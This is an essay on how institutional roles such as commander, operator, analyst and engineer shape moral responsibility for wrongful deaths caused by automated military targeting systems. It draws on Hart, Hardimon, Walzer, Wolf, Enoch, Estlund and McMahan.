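# Roles and the Ethical Responsibility of People Who Operate or Command Automated Military Systems

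## Who does what when an automated system is used in an attack

Modern armed forces use automated systems to find targets, rank them and sometimes strike them. The people involved with such a system hold institutional positions, such as commander, operator, intelligence analyst, legal adviser or engineer. Philosophers call a position a role when it carries duties, which they call role obligations. If an attack kills people whom nobody had a right to kill, who must answer for the deaths depends partly on who held which role and what that role required. It also depends on what "responsible" means, because the word has several senses that are easy to confuse.

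### One attack, from intelligence to damage assessment

Soldiers use "targeting" to mean a process that lasts much longer than the moment when a bomb lands, which is what newspapers tend to mean by the word. The British military defines it as "the command process that identifies, selects and prioritises targets" (quoted in Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*). *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) sets out who does what in that process for NATO forces, drawing on doctrine, on training courses and exercises Ekelhof attended, and on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. It describes six phases, which in practice overlap and loop back on one another.

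*Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a routine example in which a crewed F-16 with GPS-guided bombs is sent to strike a military compound.

NATO's member governments first approve broad categories of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and set limits on the campaign. A joint force commander, the officer who runs the whole campaign, then turns this guidance into military objectives and tasks.

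Analysts then study how the enemy's forces and facilities depend on one another and where they are weak, which can take many months. Target developers, or "targeteers", build a file on the compound. In vetting, intelligence staff check that the file is correct and that the compound still serves the purpose recorded there. In validation, staff ask whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) allow it, and what would happen if the compound were left alone. Ekelhof warns that skipping vetting could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the laws of war. She estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so most of the work is finished before a pilot hears of the compound.

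Specialists then work out what type and number of bombs would achieve the desired effect. Others estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings, often with software built for the purpose. The commander receives this estimate along with its uncertainty.

The legal adviser checks the plan mainly against two rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, commanders and operators make the final targeting decisions after hearing from the military lawyers, so a commander cannot leave the decision to the adviser.

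The commander hears all this at a targeting board and approves the compound as a target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because the intelligence is too thin. To approve an attack that puts civilians at risk, someone with the right authority has to accept that risk after staff have quantified and reduced it, as Tollast and colleagues explain. Who has that authority depends on the target. Commanders can delegate many decisions, while ministers and senior officials keep some of the most sensitive ones for themselves.

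The approved target now passes to an air unit, whose planners go through similar steps in finer detail. They have a duty to check what they receive. U.S. Air Force doctrine asks commanders, planners and intelligence specialists in the unit to make sure that the targeting information is valid and accurate. It also asks for an item-by-item check of things like coordinates, elevations and fuse settings, but ties that check to cases where direct electronic transfer of the data is impossible or fails. (A small detail, though it shows how a working data link can remove an occasion for a person to look.)

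The pilot is the operator here, the person who directly runs the system during its use, and may also be the last person able to notice that the scene no longer matches the file. After the strike, assessors examine whether it worked and was lawful. Civilian deaths can be hard to see from the air, so finding them may take an investigation on the ground.

All this describes deliberate targeting, where staff identify and locate the target days or weeks ahead. In dynamic targeting, staff find the target during operations, or within about a day of the attack, so the same people have far less time to answer the same questions.

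An engineer and a procurement official also shape the attack, through work done long before it. The engineer's design determines what a system's sensors can distinguish, how the system fails and what its screen shows the operator. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on AI and blame, treats anticipating a product's harmful effects as part of an engineer's role, and as a larger part when nobody can predict exactly what the product will do. The procurement official decides which system to buy, what tests it must pass first and what future users will learn about its error rate. Neither has heard of the compound, but their decisions determine much of what the commander and the pilot will be able to know.

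### Where the human decision falls in three kinds of system

Automated military systems differ greatly in what they leave people to decide. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, complain that critics of military AI often fail to say which sort of system they mean, although an objection to one sort may not apply to another. This seems true of objections about responsibility in particular.

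The operator of a remotely piloted weapon, such as an ordinary armed drone, selects the specific target at the time of the attack and controls the attack directly, even from very far away. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), classes these weapons as systems with a human "in the loop".

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees, but newer versions learn patterns from data. A current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list targets,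 rank them by importance, and choose a unit and a weapon for each, all on one screen. Maven helped pick the more than 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of over 340 a day.

Under the formal procedure, officers review every target before anyone issues a strike order, and the commander still makes the decision, as with the compound. But software now does much of the work that analysts and targeteers used to do, and the commander's approval can only be as good as the grounds shown on the screen.

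An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The last decision a human must make is whether to activate the weapon, in what area, for how long and against what sort of target. Some of these weapons have a supervisor who can step in, which puts a human "on the loop". Oimann gives the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets. Others may leave people "out of the loop". A United Nations panel reported that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator.

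According to Sari (2026), armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Iron Dome is closer to this pattern than the Kargu-2. Better sensors and machine learning are now widening the range of targets and settings. Official definitions of autonomy vary, and some people object to the idea of a loop altogether. They point out that even when no one approves the individual strike, people designed and deployed the weapon and wrote the rules of engagement. The three kinds of system still differ, but the objection is a useful warning against looking for responsibility only in the decision to fire.

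Philosophers often argue about these weapons through imagined cases. In one, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone finds a column of enemy soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender, but its software misclassifies them as a legitimate target and it bombs them. The law of war protects soldiers from attack once they surrender, so these deaths are wrongful. But no person selected the column as a target. If the drone had been remotely piloted, somebody would have looked at the soldiers and chosen to fire, and with a decision-support system, somebody would have approved a recommendation to bomb them.

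### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a ship's captain to distinguish four things people might mean when they ask who is responsible. The story appeared in a 1967 essay, which he reprinted the following year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Karin Boxer examines it in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*.

The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He drank himself senseless every night on his last voyage, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship and everyone else on it. Some people suspected that he was mad, but his doctors judged him responsible for his actions. He insisted that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the wreck. The courts still held him responsible in a criminal case and a civil one, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

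When the captain points to the storms, he is talking about causal responsibility, meaning who or what brought about the outcome. A storm or a drone can be responsible in this sense. The surrendering soldiers died because of a faulty classification, the commander's order, and whatever design choices made the fault possible. But causing a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison. Her colleagues die and she is a cause of their deaths, but it would be unfair to condemn her.

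The captain's charge over his passengers is role responsibility, which Hart ties to "a distinctive place or office in a social organization" with specific duties attached. He adds that we don't normally call every such duty a responsibility. A soldier ordered to present arms has a duty to do it, but Hart suggests that a responsibility is usually something larger, a sphere that needs care and attention over time. In the drone case, the question is whose task it was to see that the weapon would not bomb people who were surrendering. Perhaps the commander should have kept it away from places where surrenders were likely. Perhaps the engineers should have made it recognise a surrender, or warned that it couldn't, and the procurement official should have had someone test for this. The institution may also never have given the task to anyone.

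The doctors certified capacity responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains as the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about what to do in light of them, and to control one's conduct accordingly. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same elements, understanding and self-direction, at the core of Hart's thought and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. The commander and the engineers presumably have this capacity. Most writers assume that the drone lacks it, so they do not treat the drone as something that can be blamed, even though it did the bombing.

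Hart uses the term liability-responsibility for the two remaining parts of the story, the courts' decisions and the moral verdict at the end. Legal liability-responsibility makes a person open to punishment or to a duty to compensate. The moral kind is close to what philosophers call blameworthiness, or deserving blame for a wrong. A person can have one kind of responsibility without the other. For example, an air force might dismiss an officer whom nobody could fairly blame.

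Liability usually requires fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of this requirement, which has three conditions: the person's act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort that the fault made likely. The captain's drinking meets all three. An engineer's carelessness about the drone's fuel gauge would not meet the third if the gauge played no part in misidentifying the soldiers.

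Hart's senses of responsibility also differ in timing. A commander has role responsibility before the drone takes off, and has it even if nothing goes wrong. Causal responsibility and liability concern something that has already happened. Role responsibility is connected to both because a person who had a duty to prevent a harm is an obvious candidate for blame when it occurs, though that person may have done everything the role required and so be blameless.

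Even when a commander is not to blame for an outcome, it is fair to ask, "Why did you send the system there?", and there may be a good answer. Answerability is a backward-looking relation, weaker than blame, in which someone owes others an explanation and a response for an outcome, whether or not he or she is at fault. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart and Feinberg paid too much attention to blame and too little to the basic ability to explain oneself, by justifying what one did or offering an excuse.

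Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists free choice. The scientist with the fly in her eye lacked control. If a colleague had left a water bottle full of poison on her bench, she might have poured it out with full control but without knowing the danger. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether people must be aware that they are acting wrongly, or need only have been capable of realising it. A commander who never thought about surrenders, but easily could have, is to blame on the second view and perhaps not on the first.

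The commander in the drone case only partly meets these conditions. The commander controlled whether and where the drone flew, but did not choose the column as the target. The commander did not know that these soldiers would try to surrender, but almost certainly knew that machines, like people, sometimes misidentify targets. Some philosophers conclude that nobody meets the conditions for blame, and call this a responsibility gap.

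Responsibility here depends largely on facts missing from the story. Oimann separates easy cases, such as an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians, from hard ones, where nobody intended the harm or acted carelessly. This case would be easy if the commander had read test reports showing that the drone could not recognise a white flag and had launched it anyway over a collapsing army, because that would be reckless. It would be hard if the drone had passed every sensible test of that kind and nobody had reason to expect a surrender in the area.

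## How a professional role makes a person answerable

The commander's position matters in every version of the surrendering-soldiers case, from the easy one to the hard one. It gives the commander duties, so doing nothing can count as a failure. It also raises the standard for what the commander should have known. More controversially, it may leave even a commander who did everything right with something to answer for.

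### Duties that come with the position

Suppose neither a commander nor a cook at the base checks whether a drone can recognise a surrender before it takes off. Only the commander's failure to check counts as an omission, because only the commander had a duty to check. If omissions did not depend on duties, everyone on earth would have omitted to stop the drone, and the concept would not help us decide who should answer.

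Some of a commander's duties do not come from the role. In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau imagines a teacher who leads a student to safety during a library fire. The teacher may think of it as helping "my student", but would have had to help a stranger too. By contrast, Moreau thinks an officer's heightened duty to look after the soldiers under his or her command is so central to the role that an officer who ignores it has stopped functioning as their commanding officer.

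In "Role Obligations" (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the requirement's "normative force flows from the role", a claim that A. John Simmons quotes in order to dispute. The function of a bus driver's role, for example, is to carry passengers safely, so the driver owes them a safe journey even if he or she has never thought about it. In his summary on PhilPeople, Hardimon writes that role obligations "are central to morality and should be taken seriously."

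Hardimon thinks a role binds its holder only if it is reflectively acceptable, since an institution could create the role of torturer. A role is reflectively acceptable if a person who stepped back and considered it would judge that people ought to occupy it, and that it is in some sense meaningful, rational or good. Because the condition depends on what the person would conclude, a person can't escape a duty by declining to reflect. The torturer's role fails this test, while the role of commander in an army that defends its country and keeps to the laws of war presumably passes, though a pacifist would disagree.

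Hardimon's opponents are voluntarists, who think that people acquire role obligations by signing on for the role. They find it puzzling how anyone could have obligations as a sister or a citizen. Simmons replied in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that voluntarism is the standard view "for a very good reason - namely, that it is true." Voluntarists think an institution does not give someone a moral reason to do what a position requires merely by putting them in it.

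The two sides disagree about conscripts. A volunteer officer who signed on to an acceptable role has that role's duties on either account. A strict voluntarist would say that a conscript has ordinary moral duties, such as not murdering prisoners, but no moral duty to stay awake at the radar. On Hardimon's account the conscript has that duty too, as long as the role is acceptable. An essay in Boston Review also argues that free and equal citizens in a democracy owe one another military service. Moreau agrees that people can have role obligations they never chose, even very burdensome ones. But she adds that binding someone to a role must be consistent with respecting that person's own life as equally valuable, and some systems of conscription would surely fail this test.

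Conscripts and volunteers differ less in their responsibility for wrongful deaths than in the duties the job adds, such as studying the system's failures or taking risks to spare strangers. The duty not to kill people who are surrendering does not come from a role, so a conscript at the controls has it as much as a volunteer. A volunteer accepted the added duties along with the job, and it seems unfair to expect quite as much of someone the state drafted.

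The commander in the drone case had to decide where the drone could fly and for how long, find out its limits, and recall it if the situation changed. Suppose the commander heard at noon that the enemy's line was collapsing, knew that surrenders were now likely, and left the drone on patrol. The commander would be as answerable for choosing not to recall it as for giving a new order.

### What an officer is supposed to know

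A commander who truthfully says "I didn't know it would do that" may still be responsible. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, accept that people are responsible only for what they do knowingly, but they count what people can reasonably be expected to know as part of this. Nobody expects a passer-by to understand target-recognition software. What we can reasonably expect a commander to know depends on the job, and in particular on the idea that officers belong to a profession.

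The best-known statement of that idea is *The Soldier and the State* (1957) by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. *The Profession of Arms* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), a chapter of a handbook for American officers, explains the three marks of a profession that Huntington found in medicine, law, the clergy and the military.

One is expertise, which for an officer is "the management of violence", a phrase Huntington took from Harold Lasswell. It covers organising, equipping and training a force, planning what it will do, and directing it in and out of combat. Citizendium's *The Soldier and the State* notes that a military surgeon, though an officer, therefore belongs to a different profession. Members of a profession need long study to acquire its knowledge and have to keep up with it as it changes.

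Another mark of a profession is responsibility, meaning service to society. Americans let their armed forces keep nuclear weapons, administer their own legal code and use lethal force with considerable discretion, and in return expect them to use these powers for the country's purposes. The last mark is corporateness, Huntington's term for a profession's sense of being a group apart. Its members share an identity and have a large say in who may join, who advances and who must leave.

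Together these set a standard for what an officer should know, however curious or lazy the officer is. A doctor who prescribes two drugs that are dangerous together cannot excuse himself by saying he never read about the danger, because other doctors know about it and the profession expects him to. Equipping a force is part of an officer's expertise, so a similar standard should apply to what a commander knows about a weapon. Huntington applied his account only to officers. Swain and Pierce call that restriction out of date, which matters because enlisted people often operate automated systems.

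Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite the view that a commander needs a reasonable grasp of the foreseeable consequences of deploying an autonomous weapon, and is not responsible for unforeseeable ones. This would seem to include knowing which things the weapon tends to confuse, the conditions in which it has been tested, and what it does when it loses contact, but it can hardly require reading the source code. Royakkers and Olsthoorn also report the argument that if the designers told the buyer that a robot cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, responsibility passes to the commander or the state that sends it into battle anyway.

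One weakness of judging officers by what other officers know is that the standard drops if they all know very little. Swain and Pierce describe something like this with nuclear deterrence. No officer had experience of it, so economists, game theorists and other civilians became the leading experts, while officers largely remained the people who would have to carry out the plans. Machine learning may be creating a similar division, in which engineers understand how a classifier fails and officers decide where to use it. It would be unfair to blame one officer for lacking knowledge that no officer has. But an officer who knows that the knowledge is missing has a reason for caution, just as a doctor who has no idea how a new drug works has a reason not to prescribe it.

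Any competent officer knows that soldiers sometimes surrender, especially when they are cut off, and that the law then protects them. So the commander should have asked what the drone does when people put up their hands. If the answer was in a test report that the commander never opened, not knowing it is no defence. A commander who asked and got a mistaken assurance based on careful tests met the standard. If the commander asked and nobody could say, launching the drone over enemy troops would risk killing soldiers who were trying to surrender, and the commander would need a strong military reason to do it.

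### Duties to people outside the chain of command

In Huntington's account, officers serve their own society, roughly as doctors serve their patients. But the soldiers in the bombed column belonged to another society, as do most civilians endangered by an army's attacks abroad, so the account doesn't clearly explain why officers would owe them any care. Hardimon's account faces the same difficulty. If a role's function determines its duties, and a commander's function is to win battles, it isn't obvious why the role should include any care for enemy civilians.

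In *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility*, Walzer (1981) considers a mid-ranking field commander. This officer is responsible upward, to his superiors and through them to the people of his country, for doing his best to win. He is also responsible downward, to his soldiers, and must not waste their lives by, for instance, persisting in a battle he cannot win. Walzer calls these responsibilities hierarchical because they follow the organisation chart. He thinks they can be in tension but never directly conflict, since everyone on the chart is supposed to share the aim of winning.

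The officer is also responsible to everyone whose life his activities affect. This responsibility comes from being a moral agent, not from the chart, so everybody has it. The officer's role matters because it lets him affect many more lives.

An officer who considers only his responsibilities up and down the chain of command can therefore feel that he has done his whole duty even when he has committed a great wrong. Walzer's example is President Truman, who explained the bombing of Hiroshima by saying that he wanted to end the war and save American lives. This explanation covers a commander-in-chief's responsibilities upward and downward but leaves out the Japanese civilians.

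Truman might have answered that he did feel responsible for those civilians, but that his office required him to put Americans first. Whether such an answer works depends on how a role affects the holder's other moral reasons. Hamish Russell distinguishes three models. On the balancing model, a role adds reasons, which the holder weighs against the others. On the shielding model, a role has its own moral code, which excludes all outside reasons. Russell prefers a filtering model, on which the role excludes only some of them.

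A complete defence of Truman would need the shielding model, or at least a filter that screened out the civilians. Walzer rejects such a defence because an officer who spares foreign civilians only when killing them serves no military purpose treats them as the lowest rank in his own army, though they never agreed to serve its ends. Walzer calls this "an act of conquest and tyranny." An officer may therefore have to expose his own soldiers to greater risk to protect foreign civilians.

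Walzer admits that armies have no good way to enforce this outward responsibility. They can punish looting and massacre fairly easily, because these are also failures of discipline, but killing that helps to win a battle is harder to punish. The courts that tried German officers after the Second World War convicted some for killing hostages, prisoners of war and sailors helpless in the water, but nobody for siege warfare or terror bombing. Walzer considers a civilian review board like the ones some cities have for their police. But a city's residents also elect the mayor who appoints the police chief, and foreign civilians have no such power over a general. He concludes that outward responsibility will have no satisfactory institutional form until it becomes part of what military office requires.

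In modern targeting, a commander receives an estimate of civilian harm and a lawyer's advice before approving a target. Considering the people near the target is therefore part of the job and no longer just a matter of private conscience. Still, those people are not represented on the targeting board, and whoever reviews the commander's decision usually belongs to the same chain of command.

The soldiers in the column became the commander's outward responsibility when they surrendered, much like the sailors in the water. Using a drone also weakens the usual reason for taking less care. Walzer's hardest conflict is between enemy civilians and one's own troops, and a drone has no crew to protect. If the commander tells it to hold fire when in doubt, the immediate cost is a missed target. (The enemy unit that gets away may kill some of the commander's soldiers next week, so the conflict does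 not vanish entirely.)

### Answering for an accident

In the hard version of the case, the commander neglected no duty and knew everything an officer should have known, yet the soldiers died because the commander sent the drone there.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel something that a bystander, or even a passenger in the cab, does not. Williams called this agent-regret, the regret people feel about their own actions, including accidental ones. People who feel it often try to make some kind of amends. Friends will rightly try to persuade the driver that he was not to blame, but if he agreed too quickly, they would have doubts about him.

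Williams used agent-regret to argue that luck affects how people should be judged. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) looks for a less drastic conclusion. In her version of his example, two drivers have put off having their brakes inspected, each raising the risk of an accident by ten percent. One hits and kills a child who runs in front of the car, and the other gets home safely. The first driver has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the child's family. The second reads about the accident in the paper, books a brake inspection and drives to work. Both reactions seem fitting, even though the drivers were equally careless.

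Wolf argues that the two deserve equal blame, but that the first has an occasion to show a virtue she cannot name. A person with this virtue takes more responsibility for the effects of his actions than an impartial observer would assign him. For example, he offers to pay for a vase he broke even if it is unclear whether he was at fault. Wolf sees this partly as generosity and partly as accepting that people affect one another by accident all the time and cannot define themselves only by what they intended. Like other virtues, it has a right amount, which a person can exceed by taking on ever more responsibility for ever more distant harms.

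Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, goes further and argues that people sometimes have a moral duty to take responsibility for things they are not already responsible for. He distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions whether they like it or not. They cannot take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's slave-owning, because it is too far from anything they do. Between these cases is what Enoch calls penumbral agency, which may include the acts of one's young children, the acts of one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own acts. A person becomes responsible for these only by taking responsibility for them. Enoch thinks this explains why agent-regret is often appropriate without supposing that luck makes anyone more to blame.

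The drone's mistake resulted from the commander's order but was outside the commander's control, so it falls in the penumbra of the commander's agency. An officer in another theatre who had nothing to do with the drone could not take responsibility for the mistake, any more than for Jefferson's ownership of slaves.

One of Wolf's examples is the head of an agency who offers to take the blame for harm that its practices caused, though neither Wolf nor Enoch writes mainly about institutional roles. The head may never have met the victim or handled the file, and is connected to the harm through the position. Roles also make it possible to decide in advance who will answer for harm. When a lorry hits a child, the family must hope that the driver is decent enough to do so. After a military strike, survivors and the public should be able to know which office owes them an explanation. For commanders,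 this seems a good reason to prefer Enoch's view that answering for harm is a duty to Wolf's view that it is a virtue.

Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, separates three things that people mean by taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The careful commander has no fault to accept, and a false confession could stop investigators from finding the defect in the software. But the commander can assume obligations, such as explaining why the drone was there, preserving its recordings, grounding others like it, making sure the families learn what happened and pressing for compensation. Refusing to do any of this would be a separate wrong, and would not make the commander retrospectively to blame for the deaths.

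Royakkers and Olsthoorn describe a more demanding proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in which a sufficiently senior officer should agree beforehand to accept both blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as one of the burdens of high rank. If nobody agrees, the army should not use the weapon. This restriction has some appeal, because it would make someone think hard before launching. But agreeing to accept punishment does not make an officer deserve it, and if Wolf is right that blame depends on fault, it does not make the officer blameworthy either.

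### Vague, unjust and impossible roles

This assumes that the role is sensible, and some roles are not. Suppose the air force never decided whose job it was to find out whether the drone could recognise a surrender. The engineers thought the buyer would test for it, and the commander thought the buyer had. On Hardimon's account, a role's function can fill some gaps in the job description. A commander's function includes controlling the force he or she sends out, so "nobody told me to ask" is a weak excuse. It is a better excuse for a junior operator, whose role is narrower.

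People who notice such a gap may also have a duty to get it closed. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, discusses roles whose demands appear to conflict with morality, such as a financial adviser's when the adviser can pass probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. As the title suggests, a role's duties can include working to change the role. A commander has more power to do this than an operator, and so is more answerable if the gap stays open.

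On Hardimon's test, an unacceptable role has no moral force. This sounds right for a torturer but less plausible for an officer fighting in an unjust war, who surely still owes care to the soldiers under his command. Moreau allows that unjust institutions can create real obligations, though other obligations may outweigh them and leave only a remainder, something the person should still do or feel towards those he has let down. Wells (2024), in *Just Doing My Job*, likewise argues that people have real reasons to follow a role's norms even when those norms conflict with morality, and that this gives them a responsibility to reform what they take part in.

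Walzer finds it hard not to think that the First World War officers who ordered one futile attack after another were mad, and he thinks the madness extended up to the politicians who refused to compromise. Yet he does not condemn the officers further down who prepared each attack with care and called it off once it had clearly failed, though he does condemn those who did neither. So for Walzer, an officer's duty of care can survive even if the war as a whole is unjustified. Whether following the role can excuse what the officer does in such a war is a separate question.

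A role can also be impossible to fulfil. A single officer approving every target that US forces struck early in the 2026 war with Iran would have had to approve one about every four minutes, day and night. Dividing the work among several officers helps, but planners can always set a pace too fast for anyone to check targets properly. Officers are not bound by a duty that nobody could carry out, but they still have duties they can carry out, such as reporting the problem, asking for fewer targets and declining to sign. These duties matter because other people take each signature to mean that someone has checked the target, and may stop checking themselves. Whoever set the pace is also answerable for it.

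A more basic complaint is that it is unfair to make people answer for what they could not prevent. This seems right if answering means being punished, but the complaint is much weaker if answering means explaining and helping to repair the damage, because the dead soldiers' families also did nothing to bring this about and will otherwise bear the whole loss. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond, without blame, to people who cause harm through no fault of their own.

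It also matters whether the person took the responsibility on or had it imposed on them. *Responsibility beyond Control* distinguishes these cases and argues that people can take responsibility for bringing something about even when it is partly beyond their control. It also asks whether a person can take on too much. A commander who freely accepted the post, with its powers and its credit for successes, has little ground to complain about having to explain the failures, while a conscripted operator has much more.

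Willingness to take responsibility is also not a reliable sign of who should take it. Mason's *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (2023) warns that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort people's views of who is responsible, and that some groups are readier than others to accept responsibility as a result. Rank could plausibly have a similar effect in an army, leading a conscientious lieutenant to apologise for a general's decision. Attaching the duty to a named office gives some protection against this, provided that whoever holds the office has real authority over the system.

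### Fighting from a desk

If a profession sets the standard, it matters whether people who supervise machines from thousands of miles away still belong to it. *Virtue and the Reaper*, a US Naval Academy course page, asks whether sitting in an air-conditioned box on a secure base calls for any of the martial virtues. In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow (2013) raises the problem for accounts of military ethics that give soldiers a special "warrior code", since drones turn combat into a "desk job". The Lowy Institute's *Are drone pilots warriors?* describes Christian Enemark's doubts about what he calls "disembodied warriors", who have no reason to fear for their own safety and so cannot show physical courage, arguably part of what makes someone a warrior.

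Others worry more about restraint than courage. *Remote Warfare and the Erosion of the Military Profession*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked air power centre, warns that people who conduct strikes from home are caught between war and peace, and that this may erode the profession's ethics.

Olsthoorn's *Ethics for Drone Operators* (2021) concedes that honour, courage and loyalty, the virtues armies most like to teach, are not particularly relevant to this work. That could be a reason to teach drone crews different virtues, but it doesn't show that they need none. *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) instead defends the old virtues, and cites the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that those virtues still guide decisions. This evidence may not apply very well to someone who supervises an autonomous weapon from another continent, because many Ukrainian pilots fly their drones themselves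 and work close to the front, where the enemy hunts them.

The doubt is serious for anyone who thinks soldiers have special duties because they are warriors. It weakens Huntington's account less, because expertise, service to society and corporate identity do not require physical danger. Remote crews could lose their corporate identity if they came to think of themselves as technicians, or if armies gave the work to contractors whom no military body trains or can expel. It would then be harder to say what they should have known. Distance is not new for the commander in the drone case, though, since commanders directed battles from behind the lines long before drones, and their duties to soldiers and civilians never depended on being within range of enemy fire.

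## Whether a role can excuse: orders, obedience and refusal

People cite their roles to escape responsibility as well as to accept it. A pilot may say that he bombed what his superiors told him to bomb, and an analyst may say that approving targets was somebody else's job.

The pilot could be offering a justification, which would show that bombing the target was not wrong, or an excuse, which would show only that he does not deserve blame for a wrong. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, argues that criminal lawyers should not treat a criminal order as a justification, because nobody has a right of self-defence against a lawful act. If orders made obedience lawful, a woman who killed a soldier to stop him from carrying out an order to rape her could be guilty of murder. Vallini concludes that an order can at most excuse the subordinate. Some philosophers think an order can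 also justify the act, at least when it comes from a decent institution.

### The case for obeying a mistaken order

David Estlund's *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) starts with Jason, a jailer holding a man whom a court sentenced, after a fair trial, to 20 years for embezzling $1,000. Jason thinks anything over five years is indefensible, and after five he could easily let the man escape. Estlund thinks Jason should still keep him locked up, and that the court, not Jason, is responsible for the injustice the prisoner suffers. He then argues that an executioner may have to execute a man she can see is innocent (assuming the death penalty is ever just), and that a soldier may have to fight in a war he believes is unjust.

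The argument depends on how the institution reached its decision. A trial can go wrong, but the people running it try to convict only the guilty and have some tendency to succeed. Estlund calls this requirement the honest mistake standard. If citizens voted on whom they would like to see in prison, Jason could no longer say that someone else had dealt with the question of guilt, even if every vote counted equally. A government meets the honest mistake standard only if open and often adversarial public debate gives the country some tendency to fight only just wars. Estlund thinks governments have often failed to meet it.

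An order from even a good institution loses its authority if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the institution believes them to be, or if that belief is nowhere near reasonable. A fair trial could not oblige Jason to torture anyone. But Estlund thinks a soldier might have to attack a civilian whom his superiors mistake, not too unreasonably, for a combatant, once he has raised any objections. This extends the argument from the decision to go to war to the choice of individual targets, where automated systems are used.

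Michael Skerker reaches a similar conclusion from the norms of the military profession. According to Miller's (2021) review of *The Moral Status of Combatants*, Skerker derives those norms from two rules that he thinks everyone affected would consent to. Soldiers should use tactics that win wars reliably, efficiently and proportionately, and from those tactics choose the ones that best respect people's rights. One resulting norm is that soldiers should deploy when legitimate leaders order them to. Skerker compares the soldier to a judge who excludes inadmissible evidence and so acquits a guilty man. He thinks the acquittal is objectively justified, not merely excusable, because the judge decided correctly by the standards of his profession. Skerker does not extend the same protection to soldiers who systematically break the rules on how to fight or who serve a gravely unjust state.

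Miller doubts the comparison between soldiers and prison officers. Judges apply fairly precise laws to established facts, whereas politicians deciding on a war guess about the future in pursuit of a vaguely defined national interest. Soldiers therefore have less reason to rely on politicians than prison officers have to rely on judges. Targeting seems to fall between the two, because the rules are reasonably clear and the facts about a building already exist, but no defence lawyer represents the people inside.

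### The case against

Many people hold an older and simpler view than Estlund's. Feser (2026), for instance, writes that soldiers may presume their war is just unless it is clearly unjust, as an American attempt to seize territory from Denmark would be. If the soldiers are mistaken, he writes, the guilt belongs to the authorities who started the war.

Jeff McMahan rejects this view in *Killing in War* (2009). He thinks it is "deeply mistaken" to believe that war has its own moral principles about killing (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *On Killing Government Leaders*, 2014). In his view, a soldier who kills for an unjust cause acts wrongly, whoever gave the order. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), he also denies that a just institution can make it permissible to execute someone the executioner knows to be innocent. Estlund replies that McMahan must either tell Jason to ignore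 his court too or explain why the answer changes only when the punishment is death. McMahan seems partly willing to tell Jason that, since he adds that even punishing a person known to be innocent "may not be permissible".

McMahan accepts that ignorance can excuse, but in *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?* he argues that the strength of the excuse depends on how well grounded the soldier's belief was and how much was at stake. He imagines a soldier who has fairly good evidence for the false belief that his war is just. This soldier has a strong excuse if the war is small and he will probably see no fighting, but a much weaker one if he will kill many people and help bring about a disastrous victory. Refusing carries a moral risk too, because the war may be just and the soldier may fail to protect innocent people. McMahan thinks that intentionally killing innocent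 people is usually worse than failing to save them, so a soldier who cannot tell whether his war is just has some reason to refuse.

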